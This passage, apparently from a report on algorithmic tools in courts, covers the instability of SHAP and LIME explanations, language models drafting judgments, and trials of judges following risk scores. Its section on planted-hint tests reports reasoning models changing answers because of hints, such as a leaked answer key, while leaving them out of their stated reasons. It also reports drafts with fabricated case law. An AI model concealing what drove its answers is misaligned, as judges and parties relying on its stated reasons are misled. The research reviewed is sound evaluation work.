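Neither way of filling in missing facts is satisfactory. Filling them in at random can create people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old who has spent 12 years in adult prison, and the explanation then depends on the model's scores for them. Drawing facts from similar people avoids this, but the explanation can then give points to an address the model does not use, and a defendant might wrongly accuse the supplier of scoring him by his neighbourhood. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way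 and offer the first as a simplification that assumes the inputs are independent. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes a third approach that follows the causal relationships between the inputs, but it requires knowing what those relationships are. A lawyer who sees points for an address therefore needs to ask how the software filled in the missing facts before drawing conclusions from those points.

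### Unstable explanations

Two similar defendants can get very different explanations. In the two-factor example, a man one day short of his 25th birthday gets 15 points for his conviction, and a man one day past it gets none. Both explanations are accurate, because the model itself changes abruptly at 25, though the difference may look arbitrary.

An explanation that changes when the model does not is more worrying. LIME makes its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's results. SHAP was more stable than LIME in a comparison in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), but it usually involves sampling too, because the number of combinations doubles with every input. Nine inputs have 512 combinations, while the 137 items in Northpointe's questionnaire have more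 than 10⁴¹.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same output of the same model five times, each time with a new sample of 100 people as the reference group. In one example, the output was a loan refusal. One run listed the loan's size, existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the main factors, while another listed savings, checking account status and credit history.

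How often runs disagreed about the most important factor depended heavily on the data. With one type of neural network and a large set of credit records, two runs disagreed in 42.9% of comparisons. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, one on credit and one on diabetes, the usual top factor came first in 96–97% of runs. Explanations could also vary when the model was very confident in its prediction, so a defendant with an extreme score can't assume that the explanation is reliable.

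Hwang and colleagues also tried condensing the reference group into a few typical people, which made repeated runs agree much more closely. But on the large credit dataset, the top three factors differed from those based on the full data by more than the researchers' benchmark in 78–90% of comparisons. A supplier can therefore show that its explanations are repeatable without showing that they are right. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread, which a defendant can't see from a single printout.

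None of these datasets came from courts, and most court risk tools are much simpler than a neural network. The results would matter more if courts adopted complex models, which are also the models that most need explaining.

### The disagreement problem

Different explanation methods can also contradict each other about the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, 22 of whom almost always used several methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one said the explanations had often disagreed, usually meaning that the methods picked different top factors, ranked them differently or differed on whether a factor raised or lowered the output.

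Researchers seldom compared raw SHAP and LIME values directly. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that SHAP measures changes in probability while LIME measures the effect of a typical-sized change in an input, so researchers can compare only rankings or rescaled values.

Krishna and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the COMPAS labels "high risk" and "low risk" from seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants. They explained its outputs with six methods, each of which ranks the facts by their influence on the output. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants, so that facts near the top of one list were near the bottom of the other. A defence lawyer with both lists would not know which fact to investigate first.

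The disagreement was similar or weaker for a simpler model (logistic regression), and LIME and SHAP agreed closely when explaining how a model classified photographs. Some disagreement is also harmless, as when one method reports 15 points and another 30 because they measure different things. But users need to know that, and many apparently don't. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way of deciding.

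*AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no attribution method was best in all conditions. It warned that choosing one by reputation can lead to "plausible-sounding but inaccurate" explanations, which harm people who use them to contest decisions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This might make data scientists' work easier, but explanations that agree can still be wrong.

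### Testing faithfulness

When explanations disagree, a court cannot simply check which one is faithful to the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that researchers test faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One test removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. Another checks whether the points assigned to the inputs add up to the difference between the output and the baseline.

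SHAP is designed to pass the second test. The 15 + 15 points in the example pass it perfectly, but a defendant who relied on them would be wrong about what happens when he corrects his record. Even if a supplier truthfully reports that its explanations passed a faithfulness test, the court therefore still needs to know which test the supplier used.

Recent results vary widely. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested explanations of a text model on 100 cases. LIME and two versions of SHAP did better than choosing words at random. On one task, removing the words the best method ranked highest lowered the probability the model gave its answer by an average of 66 percentage points.

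*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered 116 features inside a language model and compared the actual effects with SHAP's attributions. SHAP scored about 0.26 for how much a feature mattered, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. Its score for whether a feature pushed the output up or down was indistinguishable from zero.

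Neither study involved a risk score, and a model with a dozen clearly defined inputs may be easier to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which inputs mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those inputs, but courts need it least for models that simple.

### When the parties have opposed interests

The faults described so far could all be honest mistakes. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when whoever provides the explanation wants the decision to stand. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as an engineer debugging her own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. They classify bail and sentencing decisions as adversarial.

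They argue that the provider, who also chose the model, has to choose an explanation method, its settings and often a reference group, and that each choice can change the explanation. A complicated model has no single true reason for its output, so nobody can show that one reasonable choice is correct and another is not. A provider who wants to protect the decision can therefore choose whichever explanation is hardest to contest, without saying anything false.

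Bordt and colleagues support this with small experiments. On a credit dataset with 20 inputs, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another model that had reached the same decision. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could still be quite different. On breast cancer data, SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels, so an explanation can look sensible even if the model has learned nothing.

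Researchers have also shown that such explanations can be made to conceal a model's reliance on a protected trait such as race.

The argument applies well to litigation. Suppose the supplier in the two-factor example used older people with convictions as its reference group. Its chart would give the disputed conviction 0 points, and the prosecutor could argue that the mistake made no difference. The supplier is not a party to the case, but it doesn't want a court to find fault with its product. The court that bought the tool may not be neutral either if it has to explain its decision on appeal.

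Courts usually deal with partisan experts by letting the other side call its own. This works less well here, because the defence expert could produce a chart that gives the conviction 30 points, and both experts would have applied SHAP correctly. The judge would have no test for choosing between them. But if she asked what the model returns when the conviction is deleted, both would have to answer 20%.

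Bordt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. To check whether an explanation is related to the model at all, an examiner must at least be able to submit cases and see the outputs. With that access, the examiner can test the model directly, for instance by comparing its results for different groups, and no longer needs the explanation. Bordt and colleagues admit that researchers still have to work out how much this access can reveal.

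They go slightly too far in calling the explanations useless to such an examiner. An explanation may help her decide what to test, especially if there are hundreds of inputs and she has little time. A court could also limit the supplier's freedom by fixing the method, the reference group and the number of runs in the contract, before anyone knows which defendants will be affected. The supplier would still choose the model, and the chosen method might still be wrong, but it would be harder to tailor the explanation to a particular case.

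### Finding faults and re-running the model

Bordt and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are useful when everyone wants to find the faults. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a model to distinguish wolves from huskies on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, and 10 of the students trusted it. After LIME highlighted the parts of the pictures that most influenced the predictions, only 3 still did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

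Another of their models, which sorted online posts into Christian and atheist, was 94% accurate on its test data but only 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". An auditor might discover in the same way that a court's model relies on the name of a police station or the format of a case number. Such faults affect the whole model, so an auditor can find them even if the explanations of some cases are wrong. However, the students had all taken a course in machine learning, which few judges have done.

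For a single defendant, the best use of these ideas is to run a counterfactual on the real model. The EU's Court of Justice has suggested that a counterfactual might satisfy a person's right to an explanation, but if more than 100 exist, the supplier can choose which to disclose. That problem largely disappears if the defendant chooses the change. He knows which entry is wrong, so he can ask the court to correct it and run the model again. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) treated edits and counterfactuals run on the actual model as inherently faithful, in tests that included COMPAS data. The researchers also retrained the model without the number of prior crimes, so any explanation that still cited prior crimes had to be wrong, however plausible it sounded.

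The court should re-run the model on a fully corrected record, not just change one entry. Wachter and colleagues' definition keeps everything else the same, but one mistake can affect several inputs. If the wrong conviction also brought a jail sentence, the Public Safety Assessment's new-arrest score would count one point for a misdemeanor conviction and two for the sentence. Deleting only the conviction would lower the score by one point instead of the correct three. The court also needs to use the version of the model that produced the original score, since a newer version might give a different result for other reasons.

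A re-run doesn't require the supplier to reveal its formula, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse one. But a re-run can't show whether 20% is an accurate estimate for the 22-year-old, or whether a conviction ought to count against younger defendants only. His lawyer would need outcome data and a legal argument to address those questions.

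## Reasons written by language models

A risk score is only a number, so any explanation of it has to come from elsewhere. A draft judgment by a language model already contains reasons, in the form that judges and appeal courts are used to reading. Experiments show that these reasons are often not what led the model to its proposed outcome, though a judge may well assume they are.

### Drafting systems in court

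The best-known European example is Frauke, which the local court in Frankfurt and IBM built for passengers' claims against airlines. It analysed earlier cases and produced structured drafts for judges to edit, according to Mreža's *Učinkovitost algoritama u pravosuđu pravno i moralno upitna*, an article in the Croatian trade press. Frauke was a 2022 demonstrator, and the project has ended. In *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (2026), the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts list it with tools for mass claims, separately from their language-model projects. The local court in Erding is now piloting software that uses data from the claim to draft judgments in selected types of flight case.

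Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts, planned a more ambitious program with the company Chunghwa Telecom. A trial run was due to begin as early as late September 2023, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Criminal judges were then handling about 60 cases a month, a quarter of them for drink-driving. The program uses a language model called TMT5, trained on judgments from 1996 to 2021, according to Winkler Partners' *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*. Mreža describes its output as a complete draft for drink-driving and fraud cases, with facts, legal reasoning, citations and a conclusion. The judge then reviews the draft and changes it if necessary.

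About six civil judges in Los Angeles began using the AI tool Learned Hand in early 2026 to summarise motions and draft tentative rulings, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that a judge can release before the hearing so that the lawyers can argue against it.

Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, use the term "simulated judgments" for opinions that a model helps write while the judge keeps control of the decision and responsibility for it. How much control the judge keeps depends partly on what she can learn from the draft.

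### How a model writes a draft

In a hypothetical case, a passenger claims €250 because her flight arrived four hours late. The airline replies that a storm caused the delay, which could excuse it from paying. A clerk gives a language model the claim, the airline's reply, a weather report, three earlier judgments and an instruction to draft a decision.

The software joins all this into one long text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the draft is complete. The probability of a whole draft is therefore a product:

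P(draft) = P(*w*₁ | file) × P(*w*₂ | file, *w*₁) × … × P(*wₙ* | file, *w*₁, …, *wₙ*₋₁)

Here *w*₁ to *wₙ* are the tokens of the draft, and "file" means everything the clerk supplied, including the instruction.

The draft might find for the passenger and give as its reason that other planes took off during the storm. That may be an excellent reason, but the three earlier judgments the model was given all happened to favour passengers, and with three others the draft might have favoured the airline. Nothing in the model's calculation ensures that the draft will mention the influence of those judgments.

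Whether the written reasons can affect the outcome also depends on which the model writes first. German judgments put the outcome before the reasons. If a model follows that order, the written reasons can't have caused the outcome, because it was already written. If the model writes the reasons first, they do affect the outcome, since each token depends on the ones before it, but the earlier judgments may still have influenced both.

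The Presidents of Germany's Higher Regional Courts describe a model's account of its own work as a plausible reconstruction, not an authentic record of the calculation. They add that an opaque model need not make the judge's decision opaque. If a model summarises a file about an assault at a park bench, nobody can find out how it identified the German word *Bank* as meaning a bench rather than a financial institution, but the judge can still use the summary and decide for her own reasons. This argument holds for a summary but is less reassuring when the model also proposes who should win.

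### Testing with planted hints

Researchers can't tell from the text what caused an answer, so they plant a possible cause and see what happens:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, they count the hint as an influence.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

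The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers in which the reasoning mentions the hint. In the flight case, the hint could be a note that a law professor thinks the airline should win. If the note leads the draft to favour the airline but the draft discusses only the weather, its reasons are unfaithful, even if they are legally sound.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that models' answers shifted with cues that their written reasoning never mentioned. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

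*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which summarises both studies, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. It used 498 multiple-choice questions, mostly academic, and six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not reliably higher for larger models.

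DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost double its score in the Anthropic study. Young thinks his hints were more explicit, he counted mentions more generously, and the model may have changed. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that models have become more faithful.

The reasoning mentioned the hint 79.4% of the time when the hint was that the model had got the answer from an unauthorised copy of the answer key, 53.9% when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer. Courts are more likely to supply the last two kinds of hint. A judge who types that she is inclined to find for the airline may get back a draft that agrees with her and cites only legal grounds.

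These percentages are uncertain. A second method, which began with a keyword search, put the rate for the professor's opinion at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Reasoning can mention a professor without revealing that the answer depended on him, and the two methods apparently treated such cases differently. Some switches may also have been coincidences, in which case there was no influence to mention.

The finding that matters most for courts is that hints often appeared in a model's preliminary reasoning but not in its final answer. Young measured this with a keyword search alone, so the figures are approximate:

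| Model | Hint mentioned in the reasoning | Hint mentioned in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| Average of all 12 models | 87.5% | 28.6% |

A judge who receives only a finished draft sees the model's final answer but not its reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest faithfulness rate of the models compared, but its final answers hardly ever mentioned the hint.

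Young infers that models "systematically suppress" mentions of hints. That seems too strong, because the answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short and needn't discuss the hint. A judgment is longer, but by convention it gives legal grounds, and the influence of a clerk's note is not a legal ground.

A court could ask its supplier to keep the model's preliminary reasoning with each draft. This would help, but not reliably. In a study of logic puzzles that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A judge also cannot use the length of the reasoning to tell whether it is faithful, since unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning in the Anthropic study.

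### Language models in the judge's seat

None of those experiments used court files. Legal researchers have tested models on cases, but they have mostly compared outcomes.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or not and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The human judges were more easily swayed by "legally irrelevant" factors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

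The result gives some support for trusting the reasons a model states. If a draft cites precedent and the outcome changes when the precedent does, the precedent probably did influence the outcome. But the researchers learned this by comparing four versions of the case, which a judge with only one draft can't do. The experiment also covered only one case, one irrelevant factor and one now-old model.

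The wording of the prompt is another legally irrelevant factor, and models seem to handle it worse. *LLMs in Court* tested versions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA on standard legal tasks and found that minor changes to the prompt materially affected their conclusions. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi likewise found models "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing". This is also indirect evidence against the reasons models state, because if rephrasing a question changes who wins, the rephrasing is part of the cause, and no draft will list it among the reasons for the decision.

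*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), from the University of Haifa, compares the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those given by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average. The article suggests that properly prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately than human judges.

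That conclusion depends heavily on using the average as the benchmark. If three judges impose 4, 6 and 8 years, their average is 6, and a model that always answers 6.5 is closer to it than two of the three. The judge who chose 4 may still have had the best reasons. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) used real cases and found a strong correlation between models' sentences and those the courts had imposed. Neither result tests the reasons the models give. A model could choose 6 years because that is the usual sentence, then cite the offender's lack of remorse as its reason.

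### Does it matter where the reasons came from?

Defenders of drafting systems reasonably reply that readers can judge a legal justification on its merits without knowing what caused it. Judges already sign opinions that their clerks drafted, and an appeal court doesn't ask what the clerk was thinking. If the other planes did take off during the storm, and the law makes that decisive, the passenger should win regardless of what led the model to write that justification.

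*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for judging a model by its results. Arbel and Hoffman hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the contract. Lay people were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and the models 88%. When the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models were right only about 60% of the time but still beat every human group. Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts treat such predictions as "ordinary, contestable evidence".

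The same study shows why a model's reasons need to be checked separately from its answers. Arbel and Hoffman rewrote some contracts and withheld others, and estimated that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. A draft that quoted only the contract's clauses would give a judge the wrong impression of where the answer came from, which could matter to a party who had bargained for something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman could also check every answer against the term they had hidden, which a judge filling a real gap cannot do.

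The judge therefore has to rely on the quality of the argument, and this is a poorer guide when a model wrote it. Suppose that before reading a draft she thinks its outcome is as likely to be right as wrong. A human clerk can write a convincing draft for 90% of right outcomes but only 30% of wrong ones. If the clerk's draft convinces her, the chance that the outcome is right rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

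If a language model can write a convincing draft for 95% of right outcomes and 95% of wrong ones, a convincing draft is no evidence that the outcome is right. A judge who gave the outcome a 50% chance of being right has no reason to raise that estimate just because the draft is convincing. The draft may still be useful because it gives her claims to check.

The numbers are invented, and real models are presumably somewhat better at justifying right outcomes than wrong ones, but they can certainly produce arguments for either side. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used models to write opposing arguments in each case, then used 20 other model set-ups to decide it.

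A judge can ask her clerk why he left something out, and he may remember, but a model asked the same question will generate another plausible text, which may not give the real reason.

A finished draft also makes one outcome easier to choose. The Presidents of Germany's Higher Regional Courts call this the default effect and distinguish it from automation bias, because it can influence even a judge who distrusts the software. The draft serves as an anchor, and departing from it feels like extra work. The judge in the flight case could sign the draft for the passenger after a few corrections, but a decision for the airline would need new reasons. She would be weighing the merits before anyone had written out the reasons for ruling for the airline.

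### What checking catches

Some faults in a draft are easy to prove. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out allegations nobody had made, misstated outcomes of earlier cases and made-up quotations. In Georgia, a state appeals court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake case law. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, points out that lawyers face sanctions for such mistakes, but "when judges do it, it becomes the law." A court can pick up these mistakes from a lawyer's filings as well as from its own software.

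A reader can find all these faults by checking the draft against outside sources, for example by looking up whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted words. Links to the original page, like those in the Los Angeles tool for default judgments, make these checks faster, but somebody still has to do them. In the federal cases, the litigants found the errors after the judges had ruled, and the count doesn't include rulings whose errors nobody noticed.

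Reasons written in a professional style seem to need less checking. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers gave language models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The best models, notably GPT-4.1, wrote decisions that non-experts might have mistaken for real ones, but the examiners found incorrect judicial panels, misplaced reasoning and citations to nonexistent provisions.

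Omissions are harder to find because there is nothing on the page to look up. Suppose the passenger also argued that the airline could have put her on an earlier train, and the draft leaves this out. The draft will still read as a complete judgment. The judge will notice the gap only if she has read the passenger's claim herself, which is the work the software was supposed to save. The passenger would probably notice that her argument was missing, and she could appeal if it might have decided the case.

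If the three earlier judgments changed the outcome, neither the passenger nor the airline could tell from reading the decision. The court could test for this by rerunning the model with different precedents, or with none. It would need to do so several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same file.

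## How far judges follow algorithmic advice

A wrong score or a badly reasoned draft harms a party only if the judge acts on it. Ordinary court records can't show how often this happens, because they don't include what the judge would have decided without the advice. The best way to find out is to randomly withhold it in some cases.

### The trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what it calls the first real-world field experiment of this kind, a test of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. According to Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, only one judge took part and saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases.

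Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. They knew what the PSA recommended even when the judge did not. Their counts give these percentages:

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
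| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge agreed with the PSA about 70% of the time without having seen it, so that agreement can't be deference. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which removed a little under a fifth of the disagreements. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the PSA 70% of the time when they had it, but in this table 70% is the agreement rate when the judge did not have it.

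The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed because two effects largely offset each other. About 30 defendants got cash bail who would otherwise have got a signature bond, and about 20 others avoided cash bail. Comparing only the totals would have hidden most of the influence.

To find out whether these changes were improvements, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge set cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then caused trouble. Nobody can observe what people with cash bail would have done on a signature bond, so the judge's total error rate is unknown. But random assignment let them calculate how much the error rate changed.

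Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases with the PSA and 1,000 without it, and gives signature bonds to 700 defendants in each group. Of those released, 560 cause no trouble in the group without the PSA and 570 in the group with it, so the judge makes 10 fewer wrong releases with the PSA. The two groups should contain about the same number of people who would cause no trouble if released, so if 10 more of them are free, 10 fewer have been given cash bail unnecessarily. The PSA has therefore prevented 20 errors, whatever the total number of errors was.

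In the real trial, which involved one judge and one tool, the error rate did not change significantly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that neither kind of error changed significantly on its own, regardless of gender or race. Following the PSA in every case would have done worse than the judge, with or without its help, at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have committed no crime.

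The null result is weaker evidence than it seems. The PSA changed only about 50 decisions on balance. Even if two-thirds of those changes were improvements, the error rate would have fallen by less than two percentage points, which a trial of this size could easily miss. The trial could also have produced this result if the advice helped 25 people and harmed 25 others.

Raji and Liu object on different grounds, arguing that the trial's design may have made the judge less responsive to the tool. Because people like to decide consistently, a judge who sees a score in only half of all cases may ignore it in all of them, or may start to guess what it would be in the others. In one of their models, the judge follows the tool only after seeing it in more than a certain share of cases. If that share were 60%, a trial that provided the score in 50% of cases would find no effect, even though the judge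 would defer to the tool completely if the court provided the score every time.

In Raji and Liu's other models, the judge responds less after seeing many "high risk" labels or many errors. These models are hypotheses about judges' behavior that they explored with simulations, so they don't show that the Dane County estimate is too low. But a court can't assume that a judge will treat a permanent tool the same way as one that appears in every second case.

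### A larger trial in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second randomised trial, of 9,855 cases from four Utah counties. Here the researchers randomised by defendant, so the judge received the PSA for all of a person's arrests or for none of them. The judges decided without a hearing. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they looked up online and, in about half the cases, the PSA.

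The published percentages imply that agreement rose from about 42% to 48%, almost the same increase as in Dane County, even though these judges had little other information to go on. This time the change was mostly towards leniency. Judges released 24% of defendants without cash bail when they had the PSA, compared with 18% when they did not.

The Utah judges were generally harsher than the PSA's recommendations, while the judge in Dane County was generally more lenient. Deference can therefore put more or fewer people in jail, depending on the judges and on the local table that turns PSA scores into recommendations.

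Among Utah defendants whom the PSA recommended releasing, but whose judges had not seen it, police rearrested 9.8% of those released without cash bail and 14.0% of those given cash bail. The judges who disagreed with the PSA by setting cash bail may have noticed signs of risk that it missed. Cash bail itself may also have made some people more likely to offend, for instance because they lost a job while in jail.

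Imai and colleagues argue that a risk score can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it only predicts what happens after release. A person who would be rearrested whatever the judge decides has a high score, but cash bail would not prevent the crime. Setting bail for that person counts as a correct decision under the definition used in Dane County.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to help judges divert low-risk offenders from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied sentences before and after the tool's introduction. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the results, judges often overrode the recommendations, and the tool's influence weakened over time.

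The fall in the tool's influence is some of the best evidence against the idea that judges gradually stop thinking for themselves once they have one. But it doesn't show which advice judges stopped following. They may have learned to recognise bad recommendations or simply stopped reading the recommendations, including the good ones.

Yi-Jen Ho, a management scholar, studied more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, an algorithmic recommendation against jail made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid it for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Jail terms fell by nearly a month on average. These considerable effects suggest that Virginia judges take the tool's advice into account.

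Ho also concludes that following the advice reduces reoffending. When the tool recommended an alternative to jail, about 14% of offenders reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with 25.71% if the judge jailed them. This comparison can't establish that jail caused the difference. If judges rejected the advice for people who seemed dangerous in person, those people would probably have reoffended more often anyway.

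Stevenson and Doleac's estimate was less favourable. They simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations, and found that sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have been in prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation assumes that jailed offenders would have behaved like released offenders with the same score. If the jailed offenders were more dangerous, reoffending would have risen by more than estimated.

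Other studies of this kind have found effects in the same direction as Ho's, but many are unreliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 review of 22 observational studies in which risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. They call this a small reduction, though it would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason for caution than the size of the effect. A court that adopts a risk tool often changes its bail or sentencing policy at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate their effects.

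### Which judges override well

If judges often override a tool, it also matters whether their overrides are good decisions. Raji and Liu quote Albright, who studied bail recommendations in Kentucky and pointed out in 2019 that a tool's prediction need not determine the outcome of a case. The same recommendation can lead to a better decision from one judge and a worse one from another.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) compared 62 judges in a system that assigns cases at random. Because each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, differences in results are more likely to come from the judges than from their cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of the judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations would have.

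The researchers then collected facts from the case reports that might explain the difference, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address and aggravating circumstances. The more successful judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or commit a crime.

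So a judge who has more information than the tool won't necessarily improve on its advice by overriding it. The judge must also know which of the extra facts are predictive, and some judges apparently don't. The evidence is tentative because it covers only 62 judges, but it suggests that a court should tell judges which facts the score leaves out and how well a doubtful fact predicts misconduct.

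Judges can also do harm by ignoring correct advice. In the New York City bail data that Kleinberg and colleagues used for their simulations, judges released defendants with an estimated 75% risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A good tool could help judges avoid these mistakes, but only if they were willing to change their minds in response to it.

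### How selective overrides produce racial disparity

Even if a tool makes the same recommendation for black and white offenders, judges may not follow it equally often. Suppose judges used to give probation to 40% of low-risk offenders of either race, and a new tool recommends it for all of them. Judges accept this advice for half of the white offenders they would have jailed, which raises the share on probation to 70%. For black offenders, they accept it in only 40% of such cases, which raises the share to 64%. Both groups are better off, but they now differ by 6 percentage points.

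Ho found a similar pattern in Virginia. Judges generally treated black and white offenders with the same risk scores equally harshly. When the tool recommended an alternative to jail, however, they rejected it more often for black offenders, who were 6% less likely than similar white offenders to get an alternative and served about a month longer on average. The recommendations did reduce the gap between men's and women's sentences.

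Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges' departures from the advice were associated with longer sentences for black offenders. Age, marital status and employment predicted departures toward leniency. A judge who makes exceptions for everyone with a steady job may have no racial motive, but the exceptions will help white offenders more if fewer black offenders have steady jobs. Neither study can rule out that the judges were reacting to something else in the file.

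To detect this problem, a court would need to record each recommendation alongside the judge's decision and compare overrides by race. Examining the tool's formula would not reveal the problem, even if the formula were completely public. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2024 review of 21 articles that found little evidence of racial disparities in overrides, but also few good studies. The problem may therefore be specific to certain courts or tools.

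### Experiments with lay people and professionals

In an experiment, researchers can record a person's answer before and after the advice and compare both with the truth. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, did this with 103 Americans recruited online, most of whom had served on a jury. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. Participants then saw a program's prediction, with a note that the program was right for 68% of defendants, and could change their answer.

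They changed only 390 of 5,150 answers (7.6%), moving to the program's prediction in 340 cases and away from it in 50. Agreement with the program rose 5.6 points, from 71.7% to 77.3%, the same increase as in Dane County. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%.

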